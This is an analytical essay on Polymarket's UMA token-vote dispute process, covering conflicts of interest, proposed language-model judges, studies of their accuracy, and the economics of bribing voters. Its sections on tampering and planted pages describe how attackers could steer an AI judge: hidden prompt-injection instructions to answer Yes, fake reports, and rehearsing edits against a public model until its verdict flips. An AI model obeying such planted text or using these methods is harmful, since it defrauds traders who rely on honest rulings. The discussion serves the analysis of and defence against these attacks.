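DL News initially called the disagreement over the suit a $14 million dispute. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) puts the market's volume at $237 million. If both figures refer to the same market, most of the trading took place after the photographs came out. Polymarket allows trading during a dispute, so these later traders were presumably betting on how UMA's voters would define a suit.

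Liu and colleagues treat the suit market as ambiguous. On that reading, there may have been no correct answer, so UMA couldn't sensibly punish voters for missing it. They recommend clearer wording, named sources and rules for edge cases. A sentence saying whether a jacket without a tie counted would have prevented much of the dispute. But Polymarket opens a great many markets, and someone would have to think of the edge cases for each one before it opens.

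Some bettors told DL News that a group of large traders looked for ambiguous markets where they could coordinate to push the outcome their way. The traders they named denied it, and the outlet couldn't confirm that they had influenced the suit markets. By August 2025, a backlash from users was growing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025).

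### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for buying bitcoin and almost never selling it. A Polymarket market titled "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" had a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time that day. Its rules listed information from the company and on-chain data as the main sources, with a consensus of credible reporting as the fallback.

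On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. The market was still open, and the Yes price jumped to 81 cents. Polymarket then added a note to the rules saying that no source had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation didn't qualify, and the price collapsed. Someone proposed No twice, and other users disputed it both times. The question went to a vote, which ended in a No ruling, and traders later sued Polymarket.

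Cross, in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, reports the case for Yes, which was that the rules were about when the company sold, and it sold in May. One trader, willo2, claimed to have lost $500,000 after rereading the rules and buying heavily once the filing came out. Another, who had bought about 49,695 Yes shares for around $35,000, argued that Polymarket should have written a disclosure deadline into the rules if it wanted one. The traders also asked why the market had stayed open after 31 May if only evidence from before the deadline counted.

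The best argument for No is that the market had to be decided from its listed sources, which showed no sale when the deadline passed. If later disclosures could count, a market might have to wait months for a company's next filing. That is a good reason for writing a disclosure deadline into a new market's rules, but not for adding one after the filing, when people have already paid up to 81 cents a share relying on the ordinary meaning of "sells".

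Versions of the market with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved Yes without a dispute. Those outcomes don't support either side, since Strategy had both made and disclosed the sale before those dates.

The Defiant reports more than $60 million in volume for the May market, while Cross gives $175.2 million. The larger figure may include later trading or the markets with other deadlines. Neither figure measures traders' losses.

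Clarifications aren't supposed to change a question's intent, but Polymarket writes them itself. Once it has published one, voters who want to match the majority have an obvious choice, even if they think the clarification is wrong. The company can therefore strongly influence a ruling without owning any UMA. A critic quoted by Cross said the note had pressured UMA. The trader Domer, who called the resolution a scam, blamed both Polymarket and UMA's voters.

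### The Iran peace market and the Satoshi wallets

Two weeks later, the same kind of dispute arose in a much larger market. Traders had bet on a peace deal between the US and Iran, and the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The two governments then announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Dina (2026) reported on 15 June, in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, that the $345 million market was in dispute because the agreement might not meet that requirement.

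A Yes holder could argue that no peace deal can guarantee permanence, so "permanent" must refer to what the parties intend. A No holder could answer that "interim" is close to the opposite of "permanent", and that an agreement to reopen a shipping route can leave the war unsettled. No has the better case on the wording alone, but that could change if a fuller text of the agreement committed both sides to end hostilities for good.

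Press coverage seems to have ended before the final ruling, so this market can't be counted as a success or a failure for the token vote. It does show how much money can depend on one adjective. In May, the roughly 90 million UMA tokens in circulation were worth about $46 million at 51 cents each, less than a seventh of the figure given for this market.

A more recent dispute concerns a Polymarket market on wallets thought to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of bitcoin. The market resolves Yes if, by the end of 2026, bitcoin leaves a wallet that the data company Arkham labels as Satoshi's. On 6 December, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that users had challenged two proposals to resolve the market Yes and that it was still unsettled.

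The rules here are much more precise. They use Arkham's labels as the test and cover what happens if Arkham withdraws a label or shuts down. If a qualifying transaction has taken place, anyone can find it on the blockchain. If none has, the right ruling before 31 December is "too early", because one could still happen. Precise rules evidently don't prevent disputes, but they leave voters much less to guess about.

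### Who holds the votes

Three investigations published in May 2026 examined who decides these disputes. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, used blockchain data. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises its results. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

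*Strange Judges* cites the Journal's count of more than 300 such disputes over the past year. The count is a minimum because a voter can easily trade from a separate wallet that nobody has connected to them.

Bloomberg looked at a longer period and found that nine wallets had cast about half of all UMA votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Cross quotes Bloomberg's finding that these wallets "have essentially always voted together and for the winning position".

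Nine wallets with half the votes can't reach 65% of the stake by themselves, but they can block any result they oppose by voting together, because no answer can reach 65% without some of them. Their perfect record is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. It isn't proof of collusion either, because careful voters would also agree on the many easy cases. Some of the wallets may belong to the same person.

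Devor took a random sample of 50 disputed markets from a four-month period and found voters with active bets in 36 of them, or 72%. This is far above the Journal's one in five, and chance can't explain the gap, because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The difference must come from the periods covered or from how the reporters linked voters to bets and decided which bets counted. The true share could be anywhere between the two figures, so it is much safer to say that conflicts of interest are common than to give a particular percentage.

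In all 36 markets, the voters with bets voted the way they had bet. This alone doesn't prove bad faith, since someone who thinks the answer is No may honestly both buy No shares and vote No. Still, one might expect a few of these voters to change their minds after reading the evidence during the debate, even if it lost them money, and Devor found none who had.

The penalties can be too small to deter a UMA holder from voting against a verifiable outcome, although Polymarket told Devor that they create "strong financial disincentives" to do so, whatever else a voter owns. Suppose a holder with a million UMA, worth $510,000, also owns 20,000 Yes shares in the Arden market and thinks No has a 90% chance of winning the vote. With the rewards and penalties in the earlier table, voting Yes would cost this holder about $620 more on average than voting No. Because of the shares, voting Yes would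 still be more profitable if it raised the chance of a Yes ruling by just over 3 percentage points. In a close vote, a holder with more than 3% of the stake might well raise it that much.

UMA calls the penalties small and relies mainly on the threat that a corrupt ruling would make its token collapse. Whether that threat can deter an attacker depends on the value of the stake and of the markets it protects.

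Lambur replied to Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". This may well be true of most disputes, because votes are usually lopsided. The defence is weaker in ambiguous markets, where a voter with a stake in the outcome can influence others by arguing on Discord or announcing their choice. In the Trump-Xi market, one voter's announcement apparently pushed the price above 96 cents, although that voter's side then lost.

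Some voters defend the conflict of interest. A trader called Scout told the Journal that the choice was between traders with a conflict and "morons with no conflict of interest". He is partly right, because people who trade a market have usually read its rules, and a disinterested voter with 11 questions to decide in a day may not have. But the same argument would allow judges to bet on their own trials, since they also know the cases well.

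Scout belonged to UMA.rocks, a group that offers holders a return of about 21% for delegating their voting power. It votes for them automatically, so they don't miss votes. UMA's own delegation feature only pairs one staking wallet with one voting wallet, though its documentation says that others can build pools on top of it. Domer, quoted by Cross, says that UMA.rocks has become the largest voter and that traders with positions in the disputed markets make its decisions. The group removed Scout in 2026 over allegations of market manipulation. UMA.rocks seems to automate only the casting of votes that people have chosen, so it isn't evidence of an AI agent.

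### The promised reforms

Polymarket defends the system partly by saying that votes are rare. The company told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets led to one over the past year. Polymarket has so many markets that even this small share involves a lot of money. Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year, according to Outlook Money. In April 2026 alone, voters settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, up from 79 contracts six months earlier.

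Polymarket disclaims responsibility for the outcomes of disputes in its terms, though it has paid refunds in at least one case, saying it firmly believed UMA had resolved the market incorrectly. UMA has an emergency procedure that can bypass a normal vote, but it is meant for failures such as a bug in the voting contracts, not for rulings that traders consider wrong.

In February 2025, a month before the mineral deal vote, UMA announced that it was working with Polymarket to build a new oracle for prediction markets using EigenLayer, a system from Eigen Labs. Polymarket and Risk Labs later confirmed that they planned to improve or replace the dispute process. In May 2026, Eigen Labs told Bloomberg that the project was "on pause". The company's founder, Sreeram Kannan, said that Polymarket had been focusing on expansion and that nobody at Eigen Labs had worked on the project for several months.

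Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and said that improvements are coming. The changes so far mostly affect stages other than the vote. The whitelist reduced the number of bad proposals, and Protocol V2 reorganised the contracts that carry an answer to the market. Neither changed who votes on a disputed answer or what a voter earns for agreeing with the majority. Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA.

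Competitors have dropped the token vote too. Kalshi decides outcomes itself and says it tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario. Hyperliquid, a blockchain that opened outcome markets in May 2026, leaves settlement to its network operators, who run automated newsfeed software. According to The Defiant, this system has no dispute window or token vote to fall back on. That removes the need to guess how others will vote, but traders have no later chance to object if the software misreads the news.

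## Language models as judges of disputed outcomes

UMA's voters may have to decide 11 questions in a day, and some have bet on the answers. A language model could read the rules and evidence in the Arden tram market within a minute, and it would own no shares in the outcome. Several groups have therefore proposed that models judge disputed markets, alone or in panels. Researchers have tested models on questions people had already settled, but a model acting as a judge would also have to cope with traders who try to influence what it reads.

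### One model, fixed before trading starts

In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposed a simple design in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. The creator of a market chooses a specific dated version of a model to judge it and writes the prompt. The creator commits both to the blockchain, along with the sources the model can use, so traders can inspect them before they buy. After the event, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

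In the Arden market, the prompt would include the rule about regular service and name the transport authority's notices as the source. Polymarket couldn't add a clarification halfway through, the way it did after Strategy disclosed its bitcoin sale. But it also couldn't fix an oversight, so if nobody had thought about a line that opens for one afternoon, the model would have to decide without further guidance.

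A market can stay open for a year, and a company that sells access to a language model may withdraw the version named as the market's judge in the meantime. The market's creator can avoid this by choosing a model that anyone can download. Somebody must still run the model off the blockchain, because a blockchain can't practically run a large one. Traders then need a way to check the result. They can repeat the run exactly only if the creator has also fixed the model's random choices and somebody has saved the web pages it read.

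Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for them if they know its biases. Suppose the model answers No 20% of the time when the event did happen, because it tends to require explicit confirmation. A Yes share is then worth about 80 cents even when everyone knows that the event has happened. Informed traders lose nothing, but the price still mixes the chance of the event with a guess about the ruling, which is Hall's own complaint about badly resolved markets.

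Different markets could also choose different judges. Yes shares in two markets on the same tram might cost 40 and 55 cents only because one judge applies a stricter definition of "regular service". Hall suggests trying models on small markets first, then agreeing on well-tested defaults.

### Models run by validators and jurors

GenLayer, a blockchain project for contracts that need judgement, uses many models to decide a question. Its validators, who run the network's computers and stake its tokens, each evaluate the question with an AI model and then vote. According to GenLayer, the network accepts an answer if a majority agrees, and anyone can appeal to a new, larger group of validators. The appellant has to post a bond, according to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*.

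GenLayer's validators can lose part of their stake, for example by missing deadlines, according to its documentation. A founder told DL News that the network also penalises incorrect decisions. The network has no separate record of the truth, so presumably a decision can count as incorrect only when other validators reject it.

GenLayer announced a test network called Bradbury in January 2026 and has said its main network is close to launch. It doesn't seem to have published results from disputes with real money at stake.

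Kleros runs a court with human jurors. Oxford Law Blogs explains that people who stake more tokens are more likely to serve, and that jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their stake to those who vote with it. In 2025, Kleros launched a separate Automated Curation Court for AI agents, with its own rules and fees. Kleros (2026) says it has run a series of test cases through this court to see how different AI tools respond to the questions and incentives, which is still some way from letting models decide Polymarket disputes.

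Kleros is also studying penalties that shrink when a case is unclear, so that honest jurors risk less on questions on which reasonable people disagree. With this change, a model would also lose less by disagreeing with the other jurors.

### How often models match the official outcome

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models could replace UMA's voters. Of 140,582 Polymarket events collected by October 2025, 558 had a dispute, and the study used the 259 of those that had also reached a final resolution. Each of five models applied Polymarket's rules to every market three times, and the study took the majority answer as that model's verdict.

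| Model | Matched the final outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

Token holders probably didn't decide all 259 outcomes, though Wen and colleagues describe the match as agreement with UMA's decisions. The paper's sample record reads "proposed", "disputed", "proposed", "resolved". On Polymarket, that usually means the first dispute opened a new round and nobody challenged the second proposal. Such a market is easier to judge than one that went to a vote, and Wen and colleagues don't score the two kinds separately.

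Even a match with a real UMA ruling doesn't prove that the model was right. A model that answered Yes in the Ukraine mineral market would have gained a point for repeating a ruling that contradicted the facts. If 5% of the official outcomes in a set of yes/no markets were wrong, a model that matched 90% of them could be right anywhere from 85% to 95% of the time. (An agent that only wants to vote with the winning side should care about the match, not the truth.)

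The models may also have read the rulings they were being tested on. Wen and colleagues told them in the prompt to use only information from before the decision, but describe no filter to block later pages. A web search for the Zelensky suit market can turn up articles about the ruling. If a model found the ruling in half of the cases and judged 80% of the others correctly, it would score 90%.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the 259 markets resolved to No. If three-quarters did, a program that always answered No would beat the weakest of the five models.

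Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would lead to a dispute. Four models received 12 worked examples, then judged 549 markets that had led to a dispute and 549 that hadn't, using only the rules and dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% right against 50% for a coin flip. It flagged about 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the others. If 1.3% of 10,000 markets led to a dispute, those rates would produce about 44 correct warnings and 1,960 false ones.

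GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, too far below 50% to be chance. Reversing its answers would give 60% accuracy, higher than any of the four models achieved. Wen and colleagues conclude that the wording of the rules gives only a weak signal of future disputes, but this result suggests that the text or the dates contain a signal that GPT-4o misread.

### Three models with the same evidence

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) ran a more controlled test, giving three models 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed in or after May 2025. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the resolution date. All three models read the same sources, then answered Yes or No and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1. Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.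 The third was GPT-5 Nano according to the abstract and GPT-4o according to the tables.

| Method | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 alone, the best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of the three models | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a round of debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat DeepSeek by just 12 questions. Kota calls this gain significant, but the paper reports no significance test for it. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, so they carry less information than 1,189 independent questions would.

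Accuracy depended much more on the subject than on the method. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions, 91% of election questions, 79% of politics questions, 66% of crypto questions and 58% of company questions. Kota cites a similar pattern in a 2025 test by Chainlink Labs, in which GPT-4o resolved 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket questions. It got 99.7% of the sports questions and 84.3% of the political ones right. Chainlink Labs hadn't excluded outcomes that might have been in the model's training data.

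Some of the crypto failures would be easy to fix. When a question needs bitcoin's price at a particular minute, a general search engine may return forecasts and commentary. UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot gets the price directly from an exchange.

Kota's test also leaves out "too early", an important answer on Polymarket that made up more than half of the UMA rulings Liu and colleagues classified. The models had to say Yes or No even when the sources settled nothing. Kota recommends letting models abstain in future systems.

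### Why a panel repeats its members' mistakes

Three judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of questions and the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, both figures are 10%.

An error correlation of 0 means that one model's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. Real models fall between these extremes. Kota found correlations of 0.529, 0.580 and 0.689 for the three pairs of models. If two models both have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation r, they are both wrong with probability e² + re(1 − e). With a 10% error rate, increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.6 raises that probability from 1% to 6.4%.

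In Kota's test, all three models were wrong on about 114 of the 1,189 questions, compared with about 7 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

One of these questions was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. According to the sources, the House bill would cut about $625 billion, and the Senate's cuts would be over $200 billion larger. The correct answer was Yes. All three models identified these figures but answered No because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

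Some of the correlation comes from the shared evidence. When Kota asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models wrongly answered No. If each model had run its own search, one might have found the announcement, but separate searches wouldn't stop the models from treating missing confirmation as a No.

Shared errors are a serious problem for GenLayer, whose design applies Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as judges are added, provided they are independent and each is right more often than not. Suppose the evidence misleads every model on 8% of questions, and each model makes independent mistakes on 10% of the rest. A single model is then wrong on 17.2% of questions, a panel of three on 10.6%, and a panel of 101 still on 8%. Appealing to more validators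 can therefore correct an error caused by an unlucky selection, but not one that every model makes.

Paying validators to agree could make their mistakes more alike. If a validator loses money when others reject its answer, the safe choice is to run the model most others run. A network that starts with 20 different models could end up with two or three. Validators would then disagree less often, which might look like an improvement.

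### What the debate changed

In Kota's other panel, the three models answered separately, then read each other's reasoning and answered again. Their final accuracy was 76%, lower than that of any single model working alone. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong arguments that persuaded models that had been right.

The paper's own counts don't support debate as the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The second round changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so most of the drop must have come before the debate. In the first round, all three models agreed on 1,002 questions and got 80% of them right, compared with 88% of the 978 they agreed on in the test without debate. Kota used separate prompts for the debating models, which may explain the gap.

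The experiment therefore gives no reason to add a debate, but it is weak evidence that debating does harm. The model listed in the tables as GPT-4o did worse after debating, changing 26 answers from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Its mistakes were also the least like the other models'. A panel benefits most from such a model when the model keeps disagreeing with a mistaken majority, so it may be better not to show it the majority's arguments.

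### Leaving the hard questions to people

A panel's disagreements can show which questions it shouldn't decide. Kota split the results by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Panel's answers | Questions | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agree, low confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% |
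| Two against one, low confidence | 165 | 58.18% |

If the system settled only the first group and sent the rest to people, it would handle 47% of the questions with 97.87% accuracy. Kota proposes this as a practical rule for combining models with human judges. The accuracy may be slightly lower on new questions, because Kota used the same questions to set the cut-off and to measure accuracy.

These are also the easy questions, and 12 wrong answers in 563 is a lot for a system that pays out money. With the $5 reward and $750 bond from UMA's forum, a proposer with this accuracy would lose about $11 per answer on average. People would still have to decide the other 53% of questions, whereas only about 1.3% of proposals are disputed under Polymarket's existing process. A panel like this would be more useful for advising proposers and disputers than for replacing them.

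### Newer models, different verdicts

GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Later models probably misread fewer sources, so the error rates above may not hold for them.

A test of newer models revealed a problem that better reading may not solve. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, the founder of Kleros and two colleagues describe giving the models 99 disputes between Lemon, a Latin American crypto exchange, and its customers. Kleros jurors had already decided the cases, and the models received the same instructions as the jurors.

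ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' record. Claude Opus 4.8 ruled the same way as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Of the other 11 rulings, ten changed from the customer to the company and one changed the other way, which raised the company's success rate from 86% to 95%.

One of those ten cases involved a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and hadn't.

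The two verdicts differ on which side has the burden of proof, so a more capable model could reasonably reach either one. The same question arises in prediction markets whenever confirmation is missing. A model that puts the burden of proof on Yes will answer No more often. A market's creator could run old disputes through several models, pick the strictest as judge, and quietly buy No shares. Publishing the model's name protects only traders who run similar tests.

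Wolters Kluwer suggests lists of approved models, a right to challenge the choice of model, and panels of perhaps dozens of models. These proposals come from people who run a jury system, but they make sense if models lean in different directions, because a panel can average out the differences. If nearly all models lean towards No, a bigger panel will only answer No more consistently.

### Tampering with the source

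A model that reads its source correctly can still return a false verdict if someone controls the source named in the rules. Hall describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the outcome. A model told to follow the map would have used the edited version. Polymarket could reduce this risk by requiring a second source, but it would then have to decide what happens when the two disagree.

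Another of Hall's cases involved a delay rather than an attack. A market on when a US government shutdown would end depended on the date the Office of Personnel Management's website showed that the shutdown was over. Donald Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the site didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their bets.

The delay seems to have been innocent, but it shows how much power such a rule gives to whoever maintains the page. In the Arden market, that person might be a junior employee of the transport authority. Someone with a large Yes position could bribe or threaten the employee into posting a notice that regular service had begun. Even if the authority removed the notice an hour later, a model that ran during that hour would have an official source for Yes.

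Sometimes the official source is a party to the dispute. More than $6 million in contracts depended on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. In Hall's account, a consensus of credible reporting could have pointed to the opposition. With a fixed model, the market's creator would have to specify in the prompt whether official information or credible reporting should prevail, before knowing that the two would conflict.

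### Pages written for the judge

An attacker who can't alter the official source can publish a new page and hope the judge finds it. The page may contain a false report, such as an invented interview in which the authority's director announces daily service. It may instead contain a prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to answer Yes.

Screening works better against instructions than against false reports. GenLayer's *Prompt Injection* warns developers that manipulated text can change a contract's outcome, and tells them to control the model's inputs and outputs. GenLayer also recommends "greyboxing", which means cleaning the text before the model sees it. The methods it lists are paraphrasing the text, splitting it into different units, and looking for passages to which a language model assigns very low probability. Each validator should set up these filters differently, so that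 one trick is less likely to get past all of them.

Paraphrasing the evidence may stop a strange string of symbols from pushing a model towards Yes. It won't stop an invented interview, which is ordinary prose and will mean the same thing after paraphrasing. To catch that, the judge has to check where the interview appeared and whether anyone else reported it.

A false report could also defeat Kota's rule for deciding when to involve people. If all three models rely on the same fake page, they will agree with high confidence, and the system will settle the market automatically. If the page misleads only two of them, the models will disagree and the system will send the question to a person. Kota raises both possibilities but did not test them, and says future work should plant false documents among the sources and measure the effect.

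Wen and colleagues also didn't test whether planted pages change an AI oracle's verdict, and there doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how often they do. The evidence comes from related cases, in which planted text has misled agents that hold wallets and traders allegedly flooded UMA's evidence channel before the mineral deal vote. Traders who would do that to human voters have the same incentive to try it on a model.

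### A judge that can't take a bribe

Hall's strongest argument for a fixed model is that it has no financial stake and "can't be bribed". In this respect it is clearly better than a voter with shares in the disputed market. An attacker could still bribe the people who run the model or supply its search results. Rerunning the model on saved copies of the pages it used would expose a false report of its answer, but not a page that someone had planted before the copies were saved.

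The larger weakness is that anyone can test an attack in advance. If the model is available for download and the prompt is public, an attacker can run the judge on their own computer, add a fake page to the real evidence, and rewrite the page until the verdict changes. Kota puts the cost of a decision by the Optimistic Truth Bot at about half a cent, so 10,000 tests would cost about $50. Nobody else would see the failed tests, whereas a voter who refuses a bribe can report it.

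Rehearsal is less useful when the attacker can't predict what else the model will read. If the model searches the whole web, it may never find the fake page, or may find it next to a denial. If it reads only the authority's site, the attacker can predict its evidence closely but has to get the false information onto that site. Hall recommends using many independent sources, which would force the attacker to plant several consistent reports. He also says small news outlets would be easier targets than large ones.

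Honest people can also test the judge in advance. Before opening the Arden market, its creator could ask the judge about an invitation-only ride and about a line that opens for one afternoon, and rewrite the rule if the answers were inconsistent. Once trading began, a No holder could run the judge every day and investigate if the verdict suddenly changed. Daily runs work best if the fake page appears early, so an attacker would try to publish it just before the final run. A day's delay between saving the evidence and paying out would give people time to object.

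Fixing the model and prompt in advance leaves no good option if someone discovers a reliable way to trick the model while the market is open. Changing either would break the promise made to traders, and keeping both would let the attacker win. Human voters can read about the trick and discount any page that uses it.

One compromise is to fix a pool of models in advance and draw the judges at random after the event. GenLayer's *Universal Attacks* argues for choosing validators at random because an attacker can't easily predict which models will decide. How much this helps depends on what share of the pool the same trick fools. If it works on 40% of a large pool, it fools a majority of three randomly drawn judges 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. If it works on 60%, the larger panel is worse, because the attacker's chance of success rises from 65% with three judges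 to 85% with 25. The attacker can test the trick on every model in the pool beforehand to find out which case applies.

A market could also let traders appeal against the model's verdict to human reviewers. This would protect against tricks that people can recognise, and undisputed cases would still be resolved cheaply and quickly. But a trader with enough money at stake could also appeal against a correct verdict. If UMA's token holders heard the appeals, the largest and most ambiguous markets would again depend on voters who may have bets on the outcome.

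## Whether staked tokens can deter coordinated machine voters

Voters who bet on a disputed market also have UMA tokens locked up, and UMA relies on the fear of losing money on those tokens to keep them honest. This works only if a false ruling would cost them more on their tokens than it would earn them on their bets. AI agents could change this balance, mainly by making it easier for voters to coordinate.

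### What an attack costs and what it earns

The gain from corruption, G, is what the attackers' shares pay under the false answer minus what they would pay under the true one. In a yes/no market, each share on the false side gains $1, so G can't exceed the market's open interest.

Suppose the attackers' tokens are worth V, the oracle slashes a fraction f of them, and the price of the rest falls by a fraction d. The cost of corruption is then fV + d(1 − f)V, and a false resolution is unprofitable if this cost is at least the attackers' gain, G.

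UMA slashes 0.1% of a voter's stake for a losing vote. It treats the winning answer as correct, so attackers who succeed lose nothing to slashing (f is zero), and the penalties fall on the voters who told the truth. With about 29 million tokens staked, a false answer backed by 65% of the stake would earn its supporters about 10,000 tokens in penalties, or $5,200 at the May 2026 price. A successful attack therefore costs the attackers money only through the fall in the token's price.

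In the Ukraine mineral deal market, one wallet had reportedly bet $200,000 on Yes, so the false Yes was worth at least $200,000 to its owner. At the stake and token price of May 2026, winning a similar vote would take nearly 19 million tokens, worth about $9.6 million. If the bettor owned all of them, a price fall of just over 2% would wipe out the gain. If the bettor owned a million tokens and persuaded other voters to supply the rest, the price would have to fall by 39% to do the same.

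Larger markets are harder to protect. If only 3% of the $345 million reported for the Iran peace market was open interest, the possible gain was $10.4 million. An attack could then have been profitable even if it had made $9.6 million of tokens worthless.

Liu and colleagues compared the possible gain from controlling the vote with the value of the tokens needed to do so in 3,029 disputed markets, using each market's open interest and UMA's stake at the time of the challenge. The gain was greater in 24 of them. In the other 99%, the stake was large enough in principle, but UMA has no rule for taking it from voters who force through a false answer.

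An outsider would find an attack harder, because staking new tokens raises the total from which the 65% is calculated. Someone with no tokens would have to stake about 54 million to outvote the existing 29 million, and only about 61 million of the tokens in circulation aren't already staked. Buying that many would push the price up sharply. Existing voters, or people who bribe or persuade them, are more realistic attackers.

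### Borrowed tokens and shared stakes

Attackers can also avoid losses from the fall in price by borrowing the tokens they vote with. They owe tokens rather than dollars, so a crash makes the loan cheaper to repay. UMA's seven-day wait for withdrawals rules out loans of a few minutes, but not loans of two weeks. Borrowing a million tokens for 12 days at 20% annual interest would cost about $3,400.

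Holders can get the same protection from a short sale, a bet that profits when the price falls. If the short covers a fraction h of their tokens, their loss from the falling price shrinks from dV to (1 − h)dV. If it covers more tokens than they own, they profit from the crash. Large short positions would be hard to open, because UMA's circulating supply was worth only about $46 million in May, and few people may be willing to lend millions of tokens or take the other side of the bet.

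The fall in price is also a poorly targeted penalty. Liu and colleagues object that it isn't tied to the attackers' gain in a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who lost money. Honest voters also lose as much per token as the attackers do. Budish (2018) made a related criticism of blockchains in general, arguing that it is a serious problem in itself for security to depend on the risk of economic collapse.

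One stake also backs many votes. In March 2026, UMA's voters decided about 22 Polymarket questions per 48-hour cycle. Suppose a group holding $9.6 million of tokens expects a false ruling to cut the token's price by 30%, a loss of $2.9 million. If it gained $2 million by corrupting one market, it would lose $0.9 million overall. Corrupting five such markets at once would earn it $10 million, and the loss on its tokens might hardly change because all five false rulings would lead to the same fall in price.

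### A bribe that costs nothing

The attackers so far have had to own tokens or persuade people who do. *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes the computer scientist Andrew Miller's method for bribing voters without paying them.

Suppose the true answer is No, and voters earn a reward P for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises to pay P plus a small extra ε to everyone who votes Yes, but only if No wins.

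| | You vote No (true) | You vote Yes (false) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Others vote No, without the bribe | P | 0 |
| Others vote Yes, without the bribe | 0 | P |
| Others vote No, with the bribe | P | P + ε |
| Others vote Yes, with the bribe | 0 | P |

Without the bribe, a voter does best to vote as the others do, but the bribe makes Yes the better vote whatever the others do. If every voter follows this reasoning, Yes wins and the attacker owes nothing. Voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the attacker bears the risk of failure, but they do have to believe the attacker will pay. The attacker can assure them by locking the money in a smart contract.

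*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes paid to anyone who follows instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. The first kind costs the attacker money even when the attack works, and the second is unattractive to voters who expect the attack to fail. Unlike these more familiar bribes, Buterin's version pays only when the attack fails, which avoids both problems.

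UMA's small penalties make the promise cheap to back. In a close Arden vote, someone with 10,000 tokens who votes for the losing side loses 10 tokens and misses a gain of about 5, so a bribe of 16 tokens, or about $8, would cover the difference. No can win only with 65% of the stake, so at most 35% can have voted Yes and be owed money. The attacker would need to lock up only about $8,000 to cover the largest possible bill. (The contract would also need a rule for votes in which neither answer reaches 65%.)

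That voter may also worry about the price of UMA. If a false ruling would cut the price by 20%, the voter's tokens would lose about $1,000 in value. But if one small vote raises the chance of a false ruling by only 0.01 percentage points, it adds just 10 cents to the voter's expected loss. Newman makes this argument about the miners who run some blockchains in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*. When power is spread among many small miners, each has little effect on the result and bears little of the damage, so bribing a majority is cheaper.

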